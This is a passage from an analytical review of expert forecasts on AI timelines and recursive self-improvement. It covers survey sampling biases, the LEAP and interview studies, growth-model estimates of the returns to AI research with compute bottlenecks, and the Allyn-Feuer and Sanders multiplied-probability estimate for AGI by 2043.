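A more direct test compares people who answered with people who didn't. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues looked up public information about random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. They then checked whether the groups that were less likely to respond held different opinions.

| Group | Participation | Difference in opinion |
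|---|---|---|
| Researchers in industry | 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | No clear difference |
| Women | 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | Expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad |
| Authors with at least 1,000 citations | 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted | No clear difference |
| Researchers in Asia | 84% as likely to respond as the average person contacted | Those who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier |

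Women made up only about one in ten of the people contacted, so their lower participation can't have changed the results much. The difference for Asia matters more because people who had studied there expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else combined, a gap nearly as large as the shift in the overall date between 2022 and 2023. They also gave earlier dates than people who had studied in North America in all three surveys from 2016 to 2023.

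Correcting for the lower response rate among researchers who took their first degree in Asia would change the overall date very little. They made up 39% of respondents in the regional comparison of HLMI forecasts. If they were 84% as likely to respond as the average researcher, their true share of the field would be about 46%. Because their forecasts are 11 years earlier, adding seven percentage points to their share would move the average by less than a year. The correction would also make the date earlier, whereas the objection about self-selection is that the published date is already too early.

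Nobody has a good explanation for the regional difference, and it does not hold for every question. In 2016, people who had studied in Asia gave a later median date for the automation of AI research than people who had studied in Europe. Where respondents took their first degree is also weak evidence of where they work now, since many researchers move abroad after graduating.

Neither years in the field nor number of citations had a significant effect on HLMI forecasts. However, Grace and colleagues divided about 200 people into four groups for each comparison, so they could have missed a difference of several years between the groups' forecasts.

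The largest disagreements are between individuals, whose forecasts of when HLMI will exist range from a few years away to more than a century away. Respondents may not realise how much they disagree. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 people how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist, only 10% said "a lot" and 44% said "not much".

### Researchers at the leading companies

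ESPAI probably includes too few people from frontier AI companies, the firms that develop the most capable models, and Portfolio reports that AI Impacts thinks so too. AI Impacts finds respondents through papers at six venues, where these companies have published less and less in recent years. Higher payments or more reminders would not solve this, because AI Impacts only contacts researchers whose names it has found on a paper.

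The comparison with non-respondents doesn't solve this problem either, because the non-respondents come from the same list of authors. The finding that people in industry and academia hold similar views also helps little, because "industry" includes researchers at banks, carmakers and small software firms, who may know no more about unreleased models than a professor does.

Adding the missing researchers in proportion to their numbers would barely change the average. If they made up 5% of the field and gave an event an 80% chance while everyone else gave it 50%, the average would rise to 51.5%. Their absence is a serious problem only if they know something that other researchers don't. Even a perfectly representative sample would then be misleading, because it would give their answers no more weight than anyone else's.

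### LEAP's experts, superforecasters and public

The Forecasting Research Institute recruited LEAP's experts from computer science, the AI industry, policy research and economics, rather than from one list of publications. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the Institute says it wants to map the full range of views among experts and the public, and to find out why people hold them. LEAP also surveys superforecasters, chosen for their forecasting records, and members of the public, for comparison.

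The typical LEAP expert therefore differs from the typical AI researcher. An economist may know more than a machine-learning researcher about how fast companies adopt new technology, but less about whether a new training method will work. LEAP's mix of experts could be one reason its date for AGI, 2050, is later than ESPAI's date for HLMI.

The choice of panellists also matters because the panel itself decides whether AGI has arrived. A panel with more company researchers might declare AGI sooner even if the technology were the same. The Institute at first misreported another question about the panel's own verdict. According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the project, it later corrected its report to make clear that 23% was the share of panellists whom the average expert expected to choose the "rapid" scenario for 2030, not the probability of rapid progress.

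Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists twice how important AI would be by 2040. They used a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The table's figures for this question cover only people who answered both times, which makes changes of opinion easier to detect. Of these people, 264 were experts or superforecasters.

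| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest software tasks AI can do with 80% success by the end of 2026 (median) | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year AI can do eight-hour software tasks with 80% success (median) | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Importance of AI by 2040, asked in 2025 (mean) | 7.86 | 7.50 | 7.18 |
| Importance of AI by 2040, asked in 2026 (mean) | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
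| Expect AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

The first two rows use a benchmark from METR, a research organisation that rates software tasks by how long they take a human expert. The three groups gave similar forecasts for the end of 2026 but differed by up to nine years on when AI would manage eight-hour tasks. When the survey opened in April 2026, the best AI systems could do tasks of about an hour and a half. The median expert expected that length to grow by a factor of 2.3 in about eight months. It would have to grow by a similar factor again to reach eight hours, and the median expert expected that to take until 2030. The public's answers imply an even sharper slowdown, with the length doubling in eight months and then taking about a decade to grow by a factor of 2.7.

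Panellists may have expected progress to slow that much, but it seems at least as likely that they answered the two questions separately and never compared their answers. If so, much of the gap between the public's 2037 and the experts' 2030 may reflect how people imagine the more distant future in general, because the groups disagreed little about the coming months.

Portfolio reports that the public also expected less progress than the experts in 71% of LEAP's forecasts. For example, the median expert thought generative AI would assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030, while the median member of the public thought 10%. But the experts expected much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies.

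Superforecasters' answers do not always fall between those of the experts and the public. They gave the earliest date for eight-hour tasks, and their estimate of AI's importance rose about twice as much as the experts' did. The level they most often chose as likeliest was "technology of the decade" in 2025 and "technology of the century" by spring 2026. Most superforecasters are not AI specialists, so enthusiasm for their own field is unlikely to explain their early dates.

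One of LEAP's recent waves covered AI research and development, the work that AI would have to take over for an intelligence explosion to begin. Because LEAP surveys the same panel repeatedly, the Institute can compare one person's answers on several subjects. It could check, for example, whether panellists who expect AGI early also expect AI to speed up research more. The 16% estimate for explosive progress by 2043 could not account for any such link.

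### Interviews with 25 researchers

Large surveys collect numbers but few reasons, and they reach few people at frontier companies. The interview study by Field and colleagues is stronger in both respects. In August and September 2025, they spoke to 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each about AI that automates AI research. About 14% of the 182 people they invited agreed, close to ESPAI's response rate.

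Field and colleagues recruited seven interviewees who had written papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, and eight from workshops at two machine-learning conferences. The other ten came from recommendations by earlier interviewees or from contacts made through MATS, a training programme for AI safety research that also funded the study. To include sceptics, they asked interviewees to suggest people who might disagree with them.

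| Affiliation | Interviewees |
|---|---|
| Frontier AI company | 7 |
| Formerly at a frontier AI company | 4 |
| Academia (three professors, one postdoctoral researcher, five PhD students) | 9 |
| Other industry | 3 |
| Non-profit organisation | 2 |

Eleven of the 25 interviewees had worked at a company counted as frontier (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI), a far larger share than one would expect in any survey of authors.

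Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Eighteen said it would make other risks worse, for example because faster progress would bring dangerous capabilities sooner. In 17 interviews, people worried that institutions and public understanding would fall behind. Six people were concerned that whoever automated research first could gain a lead that nobody else could close.

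Sixteen of the 25 interviewees expressed doubts about explosive growth on technical grounds. At least eleven of them must also have named automated AI research among the most serious risks. It is reasonable to hold both views, since AI that merely doubled the speed of research could cause serious problems without any explosion. Only two interviewees clearly rejected the idea that AI systems could improve themselves recursively.

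Seventeen interviewees described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at writing code and then gradually takes over more of the research. Most of those at frontier companies thought steady improvements would be enough to get there. Academics were more divided, and several expected major obstacles that would need new ideas to overcome. But one professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, and one company researcher expected gradual change rather than a sudden breakthrough.

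All the company researchers said they regularly discussed recursive improvement at work, and some said their leaders encouraged these discussions. Academics often said they had given the subject little thought. One PhD student said that anyone who raised such ideas in academic circles risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

The interviews also suggest a regional pattern that is hard to reconcile with ESPAI. A professor from China said that people there did not think an intelligence explosion was possible, or thought it was years away, and that Chinese companies cared mostly about applications. Interviewees with experience in Germany or Britain described similar scepticism. Yet ESPAI respondents who studied in Asia expect HLMI sooner than others. Both could be true, because someone can expect very capable machines soon and still doubt that they will cause an intelligence explosion.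 But one professor's impression of China is much weaker evidence than several hundred survey answers, and the ESPAI result covers Asia as a whole.

### What 25 interviews can show

A small, hand-picked sample can show that certain views exist and what reasons people give for them. If a company researcher says that colleagues discuss self-improvement every week, this happens in at least one team at one company, and surveys of authors would probably miss it.

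A sample of 25 is too small to show how common a view is among AI researchers. Twenty of the 25 (80%) named automation as a top risk. Even if they had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of the whole field would run from about 61% to 91%. The sample was not random, because some participants had written about self-improvement and others were recruited through a network of people who work on AI safety. Both groups are more likely than most researchers to consider the subject important, so the share in the whole field is probably lower than 80%.

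Comparisons between the groups are weaker still. Suppose six of seven company researchers and four of nine academics saw a clear path to automated research. Even if the two groups held the same views overall, a difference at least that large would occur by chance in about one sample in seven. The published counts also depend on how the transcripts were read. Field did the thematic coding alone, so we don't know whether a second reader would have agreed. The researchers used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, to sort the transcripts for the charts of people's positions.

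At least one of the totals is unclear. In their abstract, Field and colleagues write that 17 of the 25 people expected companies to keep their most capable research systems increasingly for internal use. But of the 20 who took a clear position in the detailed results, ten expected internal use, four expected public release and six thought it would depend on the circumstances. The 17 may include people who expected a mixture of internal use and public release. In both counts, more people expected internal use than public release, but the exact numbers deserve little weight.

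Field and colleagues note that two earlier interview studies were smaller than theirs. Owen interviewed eight researchers in 2024 about the kinds of work that go into AI research and when AI might be able to do each. Leibowich, Jurkovic and Davidson asked five researchers what would still hold back progress in a hypothetical scenario where AI had fully automated AI research. The three studies together cover at most 38 people and are more useful for suggesting questions for a large survey than as a substitute for one.

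### Why company researchers and academics might disagree

If the gap between companies and academia is real, one explanation is that people inside the companies have better information. They use models months before the public does and can see how much those models speed up their colleagues' work. A researcher who used to work at a frontier company told Field and colleagues that insiders had seen how fast AI improved every two years, while the arguments people raised along the way turned out to be false. This advantage would grow if companies kept their best research systems to themselves, as many interviewees expected.

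The other explanation is that companies attract people who strongly believe in advanced AI and reward that belief. Several interviewees at the companies said such people often leave academia to join. Employees may also own shares that rise in value if investors expect rapid progress. Sceptical interviewees pointed out that companies depend on investors and so have a reason to exaggerate.

Academics also have incentives, and theirs favour doubt. AI has a long history of broken promises, and reviewers reward criticism. One professor said that scepticism is part of academic culture, and that someone who doesn't criticise appears not to know enough. An academic who privately thought an intelligence explosion likely might therefore keep quiet, or never look into it.

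The company researchers were interviewed anonymously, so they are less likely to have been trying to impress investors. They could still be sincerely biased, because people who have staked their careers on rapid progress may find the evidence for it more persuasive than they otherwise would.

Former employees could help to separate the explanations, since they have had inside information but may no longer have the same interests. The four in the study had mixed views about how clear the path was, but four people are too few to show why. Belief might weaken once the incentives are gone, but it could equally be that their information was out of date or that people with doubts are more likely to leave.

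Most superforecasters have no access to unreleased models and no career in AI, yet they gave earlier dates than LEAP's experts for both AGI and eight-hour software tasks. So people can arrive at fairly short timelines from public information alone. This counts against the idea that short timelines are only a product of company culture, though it doesn't show that the even shorter timelines of some company leaders are right. Past accuracy doesn't yet favour either shorter or longer timelines. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, people who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected it later.

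Inside information probably helps most with questions about the near future. Someone who has used next year's model for a month has a real advantage in predicting which software tasks AI will be able to do next year. The advantage is much smaller for predicting an intelligence explosion, because that depends on what happens after AI has taken over most research, which nobody at any company has seen yet. A company researcher's confidence about that is based largely on the same kind of extrapolation that an academic could make from published results.

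## Why do experts disagree about rapid self-improvement?

Experts disagree mainly about whether each improvement in AI would make the next one arrive sooner. AI systems already help build their successors. But improvements get harder to find, and finding them takes computing power and human judgement that better software may not replace. Published estimates of the net effect fall on both sides of the level at which progress would start to accelerate by itself. A rough calculation from September 2026 puts the current effect below that level, though probably rising towards it.

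Experts disagree partly because they use the same terms differently. METR (2026) notes that some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any contribution AI makes to its own development, while others reserve it for growth that is faster than exponential or needs no people. "Intelligence explosion" also has more meanings than the three used in the surveys. Chan and colleagues use it for years of progress compressed into months or less. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define it as capabilities going to infinity in finite time, but focus instead on "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI speeds up its own progress without any growth in chips or human labour.

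### A model of AI improving AI

Most of the debate uses a model that economists developed for ordinary technologies. Let S be the level of AI software, measured for instance by how little computing power a given task takes, and let R be the research effort that goes into improving it. Then:

growth rate of S = c × R^λ × S^(−β)

Here c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate, and λ is lower if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder improvements become as software gets better. If β is 1, the same effort produces half the growth rate once S has doubled.

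With human researchers, growth slows down unless companies keep hiring. If AI does the research, the workforce can grow without new people or new chips. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same hardware, so R rises in proportion to S. Putting S in place of R gives:

growth rate of S = c × S^(λ−β)

The growth rate now rises with S if r = λ/β is above 1. This ratio, the returns to research effort, is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input.

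If λ = 1 and β = 0.8, r is 1.25. Each doubling of software needs 1.74 (2^0.8) times as much research as the last, but twice as many AI researchers are working on it, so it takes 0.87 times as long. If β is 1.25 instead, r is 0.8, and each doubling needs 2.38 times as much research and takes 1.19 times as long. The table shows both cases, starting from a doubling that takes six months.

| | β = 0.8 (r = 1.25) | β = 1.25 (r = 0.8) |
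|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second doubling | 5.2 months | 7.1 months |
| Fifth doubling | 3.4 months | 12 months |
| Tenth doubling | 1.7 months | 29 months |
| Total improvement after 3.5 years | About 100,000-fold | About 30-fold |

In the accelerating case, progress is ten times faster after three and a half years. That is within the five years in ESPAI's explosion argument, but that argument is about all technology, while the model covers only AI software. A few months later, software in the model becomes infinitely good. This is impossible because computers have physical limits, so r must eventually fall below 1. Much depends on how far software could improve before then.

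Eth and Davidson (2025) point out in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that progress could still be very fast for a time if r is below 1. Full automation could add so many AI researchers at once that software's doubling time drops to a month. With an r of 0.7, each doubling would then take about 35% longer than the last, but software would still improve about thirtyfold in the first year.

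The size of that first jump is uncertain. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day, and that an AI system uses about 500,000 on a research task lasting up to eight hours. That would be enough for 20 million AI researchers, give or take a factor of ten. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would need no more computation than today's. Eth and Davidson consider the possibility that early ones would need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people.

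### How large is r?

The case for an r above 1 rests on the history of AI software. In computer vision, the computing power needed for a given result fell quickly between 2012 and 2022, while the number of researchers grew more slowly. Eth and Davidson cite an Epoch AI estimate of 1.4 for r in this field, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI's central estimates for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard type of optimisation problem), 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles called satisfiability problems.

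In *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, according to Chan and colleagues, but only one of the three 90% intervals is entirely above 1. The widest interval is 0.38 to 2.7.

Chan and colleagues averaged these results to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Each doubling would then take 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, a recent estimate of the current pace, progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months, and a year's worth of progress at today's speed would take five weeks.

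That result is sensitive to small changes in the exponents. If λ falls to 1.10, r is still above 1, but a tenfold acceleration takes between five and six years and requires software to become more than a hundred billion times better, compared with about 360 times in the original calculation. Progress might well reach a physical limit first. So even someone who is sure that r is above 1 can doubt that an explosion would follow.

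The data behind these estimates are poor. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by the number of people publishing in a field, which misses useful work in neighbouring fields. They measured progress by how efficiently a model can be trained, but the number of AI systems a company can deploy as researchers depends on how efficiently a model can be run. Chips also improved and multiplied over the same period. Some methods, including the transformer design behind today's language models, bring large gains only with a lot of computing power, so part of what looks like better software may be the effect of more hardware. That would make the estimates of r too high. They could also be too low, because most of them leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use tools.

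Even the choice between published growth rates can move the result across the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, a shortcut that works when progress is steady. They assume that both triple every year, which gives a return of 1. But the estimates of efficiency growth they review range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. If research effort still triples, the return is 0.4 with the lowest figure (ln 1.5 / ln 3) and 2.1 with the highest. These figures partly measure different things, since the lowest is for the main training of small models and the highest covers the whole process of building a model. Nobody has settled which is right for this purpose.

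*How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) went further and estimated how dramatic the acceleration would be. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that half the inputs for one part of the estimate were guesses by five employees of AI companies. The reader thought crude estimates could be useful, but worried that the formal presentation would make people mistake them for evidence. The same worry applies to any forecast from this model, including the 17-month figure above.

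Field and colleagues cite a more general objection from the AI researcher François Chollet, who argues that diminishing returns and other basic constraints would prevent a rapid escape from human understanding and control. In agriculture, drug development and computer hardware, steady progress has required more and more researchers. But the model already includes diminishing returns, through β. Evidence that ideas get harder to find shows that β is above zero, whereas a fizzle requires β to be larger than λ. The older industries are also an imperfect guide, because better AI could add to the research workforce in a way that better crops did not.

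### Would computing power hold research back?

The model so far covers only the thinking involved in research. AI researchers also run experiments, which occupy chips for days or weeks, and a software-only explosion can use only the chips that already exist.

Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, six for thinking and programming and four for running experiments. If AI does the thinking and programming 100 times faster, the project takes 4.06 weeks, which is about 2.5 times faster. Making the AI even faster would hardly help, because the experiments alone take four weeks. For the whole project to be ten times faster, the experiments would have to take less than a week.

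The dispute is about how far better thinking can replace computing power. A clever researcher might need less of it by designing smaller experiments or skipping those unlikely to work. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, enough extra thinking can make up for a lack of chips, and acceleration still requires r above 1. If σ is below 1, research effort hits a ceiling however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then be possible only if improvements became easier to find as software got better, in which case a fixed team of people could produce one without AI. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider that fairly implausible.

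They estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages during that period. If companies responded by using far more of it per employee, that suggests one can easily replace the other. This approach gave an estimate of 2.6, well above the threshold.

Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments instead of raw computing power. The largest models were growing, so an experiment close to their size became more expensive even though computing power got cheaper. This gave a σ of about −0.1, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. When σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest models.

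Neither result is strong, because the data include only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and the staff numbers include people who don't do research. Whitfill and Wu also had no yearly figures for the computing power used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of that used for training. That assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant, which they admit could make the second estimate badly wrong.

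At σ = 1, halfway between the two cases, acceleration depends on how much weight computing power has in research. With the averages Chan and colleagues used, acceleration would stop once that weight exceeded about 28%, because 72% of 1.40 is roughly 1.01. This is a rough comparison because the 1.40 comes from counting researchers while their supply of chips was also growing. But it shows that computing power could prevent an explosion without being an absolute barrier.

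Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Whitfill and Wu argue that these algorithms also make the largest models more powerful, so an experiment has to be more ambitious to stay close to them, and the same chips can't run any more experiments of that kind than before. Eth and Davidson's reply therefore works only if small experiments remain informative. Researchers already extrapolate from very small training runs to much larger ones, and AI might get better at it. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed and say that more data is needed to settle the question.

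Hardware might also limit the benefit of new algorithms. If most new methods help only in larger training runs, automated researchers could discover many of them but have too few chips to benefit. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a less pessimistic reading of past progress. Companies expected more chips every year, so they had good reason to look for methods that suited large training runs. With a fixed supply, they might have found other methods.

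Training time also limits the pace of improvement. Training a leading model can take three months or more, and if every new generation needed a run that long, there could be at most four a year. Companies could partly avoid this limit by repeatedly improving an existing model after its main training, though nobody knows how much improvement this can produce.

People can be a bottleneck for the same reason as experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a large set of tasks that must all be done, some of them only by humans. Better software lets each chip do more AI research and also shrinks the share of human-only tasks. If those tasks take a fifth of the time on a project, more efficient AI can never make the project more than five times faster. Reducing that share to a tenth raises the limit to ten. Even if AI became a thousand times more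 efficient, the gains would therefore soon stop speeding up research further unless it also learned to do new tasks.

### Are today's methods enough?

Forecasts of rapid self-improvement assume that AI can take over research, but many researchers doubt that current methods will get it there. In a survey for the 2025 presidential panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. They answered before AI systems wrote most of the code at the leading AI companies.

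However, an intelligence explosion requires AI that is good at AI research, which may not have to be AGI. AI research takes place on computers and often produces a clear score. An AI system can change a training program, run it and see within hours whether the result is better. If such systems became good enough, they might discover the methods that today's systems lack. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of an AI that tries to raise benchmark scores and finds an algorithm that lets models keep learning while people use them.

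It is unclear whether models' skill at raising scores extends to finding new ideas. Cunningham and colleagues report that models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, but often fail at complex debugging. Chan and colleagues say that GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that OpenAI's experienced researchers can complete. The evidence on creativity is also mixed. Reviewers in one experiment rated AI's research ideas highly compared with people's, but another group that tried to automate whole projects found weaknesses in both choosing ideas and carrying them out. One automated system wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, although workshops can have lower standards than the main conference.

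If AI could improve only some parts of AI development, the result might be what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Progress would accelerate while the easy gains lasted, then slow down until AI learned to improve the remaining parts. For example, if two steps of a training process each use half of the computing power, and AI cuts one step's use to almost nothing, the whole process becomes only about twice as efficient. Some steps also have little room for improvement. A program that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can at best double its speed.

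Data may be one of those parts. According to Chan and colleagues, text on the internet is on track to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace of progress. In mathematics and programming, companies get around this by having models generate their own attempts and learn from the ones that pass a check. But in biology, checking an answer may take months in a laboratory. AI research is closer to programming in this respect, so AI might get much better at improving itself while progressing slowly in other sciences.

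### Would other technology speed up too?

Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration limited to such narrow abilities is more likely in the near term than a broad one. In their model, the loop needs only the abilities that help improve algorithms, so it can keep accelerating even if AI gets no better at running a hospital or designing a bridge. A researcher could therefore expect an explosion in AI software but still give a low answer to ESPAI's question about global technological improvement.

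*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that other technology would follow, and then industry. It uses much the same growth equation but divides research inputs into thinking and everything else, such as equipment and materials. Salaries make up about 70% of American research spending, so thinking gets an exponent of 0.7. If AI increased the amount of thinking a thousandfold and nothing else changed, research effort would rise about 126-fold (1,000^0.7).

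That result depends on the same assumption about substitution as the argument over chips. In the equation, extra thinking can make up for missing equipment indefinitely. If the other 30% were a fixed part of every project, like the weeks of waiting for experiments, research could never become more than about 3.3 times faster (1/0.3). Drug development probably lies between these two cases. Better predictions could save a company from testing many useless compounds, but they wouldn't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for two years.

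Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to a later step in the argument, from more capable AI to economic change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that inventions change the economy only as people and organisations learn to use them, which happened slowly with electricity and will happen slowly with AI. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* also separates faster progress in models from effects on society, and suggests that more capable AI would remove fewer of the obstacles than people often assume. This view fits a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, in which nine in ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

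But firms that have gained little from today's AI could gain much more from systems that do whole jobs. And if a better model brings an AI company more revenue or investment, the company can buy more chips and build an even better one, even while most businesses have barely changed. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes other such loops that wouldn't need superintelligence, and estimates that they might take five to 20 years instead of a few months.

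Politics could interrupt any self-improvement loop that needs more hardware. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. A software-only intelligence explosion would be harder to stop this way because it could run in existing data centres.

### How strong is the loop now?

The AI companies publish some measures of how much of their research is done by AI. The measures in the table come from Chan and colleagues and from Cunningham and colleagues.

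| Measure | Change | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's approved code written by AI | Low single digits to over 80% | January 2025 to May 2026 |
| Share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completes with only high-level supervision | 1% to 26% | March to August 2026 |
| Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | Up about eightfold | 2024 to second quarter of 2026 |
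| How often Anthropic's Claude made better research decisions than people | 50% to 64% | 2025 models to April 2026 |
| Share of OpenAI's research computing used to run AI for internal coding | Up 100-fold | Six months to July 2026 |

All of these have risen quickly, but none measures how much faster AI is improving. A company can produce eight times as much code without making eight times as many discoveries, especially if the code is longer than it needs to be. We can infer little about the current share from the 100-fold increase, since OpenAI may have started from a very small one. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work behind the 26% figure, as it noted in its September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development.

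Estimates of AI's effect on productivity vary a lot. Anthropic's staff reported being about four times as productive with Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, while technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. People sometimes misjudge how much AI helps them. When METR measured the effect of early-2025 AI tools on experienced programmers, it found the tools had made them less productive.

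Cunningham and colleagues used such figures to test whether the loop can sustain itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models on a common scale using their results on many benchmarks. Doubling the efficiency of AI software adds about 4.5 points. With their estimated return of 1, the loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points double research effort, which means each point must raise it by about 15%.

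Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown any benefit from AI tools. If productivity has quadrupled since then, it has grown by about 9% per point. To reach the threshold, productivity would have had to grow roughly tenfold.

This also explains why the loop can be too weak today even if r is above 1. The simple model assumes AI does all the research, so doubling software efficiency doubles research effort. At 9% per point, a doubling currently raises research effort by less than 50%, because much of the research still depends on people and experiments.

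The 15% threshold is a loose estimate that assumes efficiency triples every year. If efficiency instead improves tenfold a year, the highest published estimate, and the other figures stay the same, the threshold falls to about 7% and the reported gains would be enough to sustain the loop. Another published estimate, 2.5-fold a year, raises the threshold to about 18%. The finding that the loop is not yet self-sustaining therefore depends on a number that experts still dispute, although the fourfold figure is probably exaggerated, which supports the finding.

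An average over 16 points could also hide a recent increase in the gain per point. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the average would still be 9%, but the latest gains would be about 17% per point, already above the threshold. Nobody has published data showing whether this has happened. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is probably growing, and Chan and colleagues expect newer systems to be approaching the threshold.

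Forecasters were more doubtful when METR asked them a related question in August 2025, whether the growth of effective computing power, which counts both chips and better software, would triple in speed by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. They answered before most of the increases in the table, so their estimates might be higher now. The economists who built the newer model have not ruled out a large acceleration either. Two of them wrote in METR's note that it could fizzle out if data, computing power or experiments ran short, or if AI's skills were limited to certain algorithms or to research and development. They did not find the evidence for any of these obstacles overwhelming.

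## How did one estimate for 2043 come out below 1%?

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders listed ten things that would all have to happen, gave each a probability between 16% and 95%, and multiplied them to get 0.4%. That is about a hundredth of the roughly 42% for HLMI by the same year in the 2023 ESPAI. The difference between the two targets explains at most about a tenfold gap. The rest comes mainly from the low probabilities they gave to fast learning and cheap operation, and from multiplying ten probabilities together, since the product can easily be tiny even when the doubt about each step is moderate.

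Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI, writing in a personal capacity. They expected AI to advance enormously over the following twenty years but still fall short of the threshold they had set.

### The target and the ten conditions

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote the paper for Open Philanthropy's essay contest and used the contest's definition of AGI. Schukraft and Favaloro (2023), in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, defined AGI as something like AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks, at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders called this transformative AGI and put human cost at $25 an hour. A system that could do every job but cost $200 an hour would not qualify, and neither would one that did all office work very cheaply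 but couldn't repair a roof.

The table gives their ten probabilities. Each one assumes success at every earlier step. The last column is the product up to that point.

| Condition, by 2043 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running the AI costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
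| Companies invent good, cheap robots and build them in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself does not cause a derailing delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

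The multiplication is correct, and it follows a basic rule of probability:

P(all ten) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1 and 2) × … × P(10 | 1 to 9)

The estimate is so small mainly because of the first three conditions, which alone bring it down to 3.8%. War, regulation and the other possible derailments together leave a 38% chance of getting through, so someone who ruled them all out would still end up at only 1.1%.

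The deadline matters too. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought transformative AGI substantially more likely beyond 2043.

### Changing the numbers

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invited readers to substitute their own probabilities and predicted that few would get above 10%. The table shows some alternatives, starting with changes to the steps that reduce the product most.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Original figures | 0.4% |
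| Running cost 60% instead of 16% | 1.5% |
| The same, with learning speed 80% instead of 40% | 3.0% |
| The same, with chips and power 80% instead of 46% | 5.2% |
| First five conditions 90% each, derailments unchanged | 22% |
| All ten conditions 80% each | 11% |
| All ten conditions 90% each | 35% |

Three large changes multiply the estimate by 13 but raise it only to about 5%. To reach 50%, a forecaster would have to give the ten conditions an average probability of about 93%, and few people are that confident in forecasts twenty years ahead.

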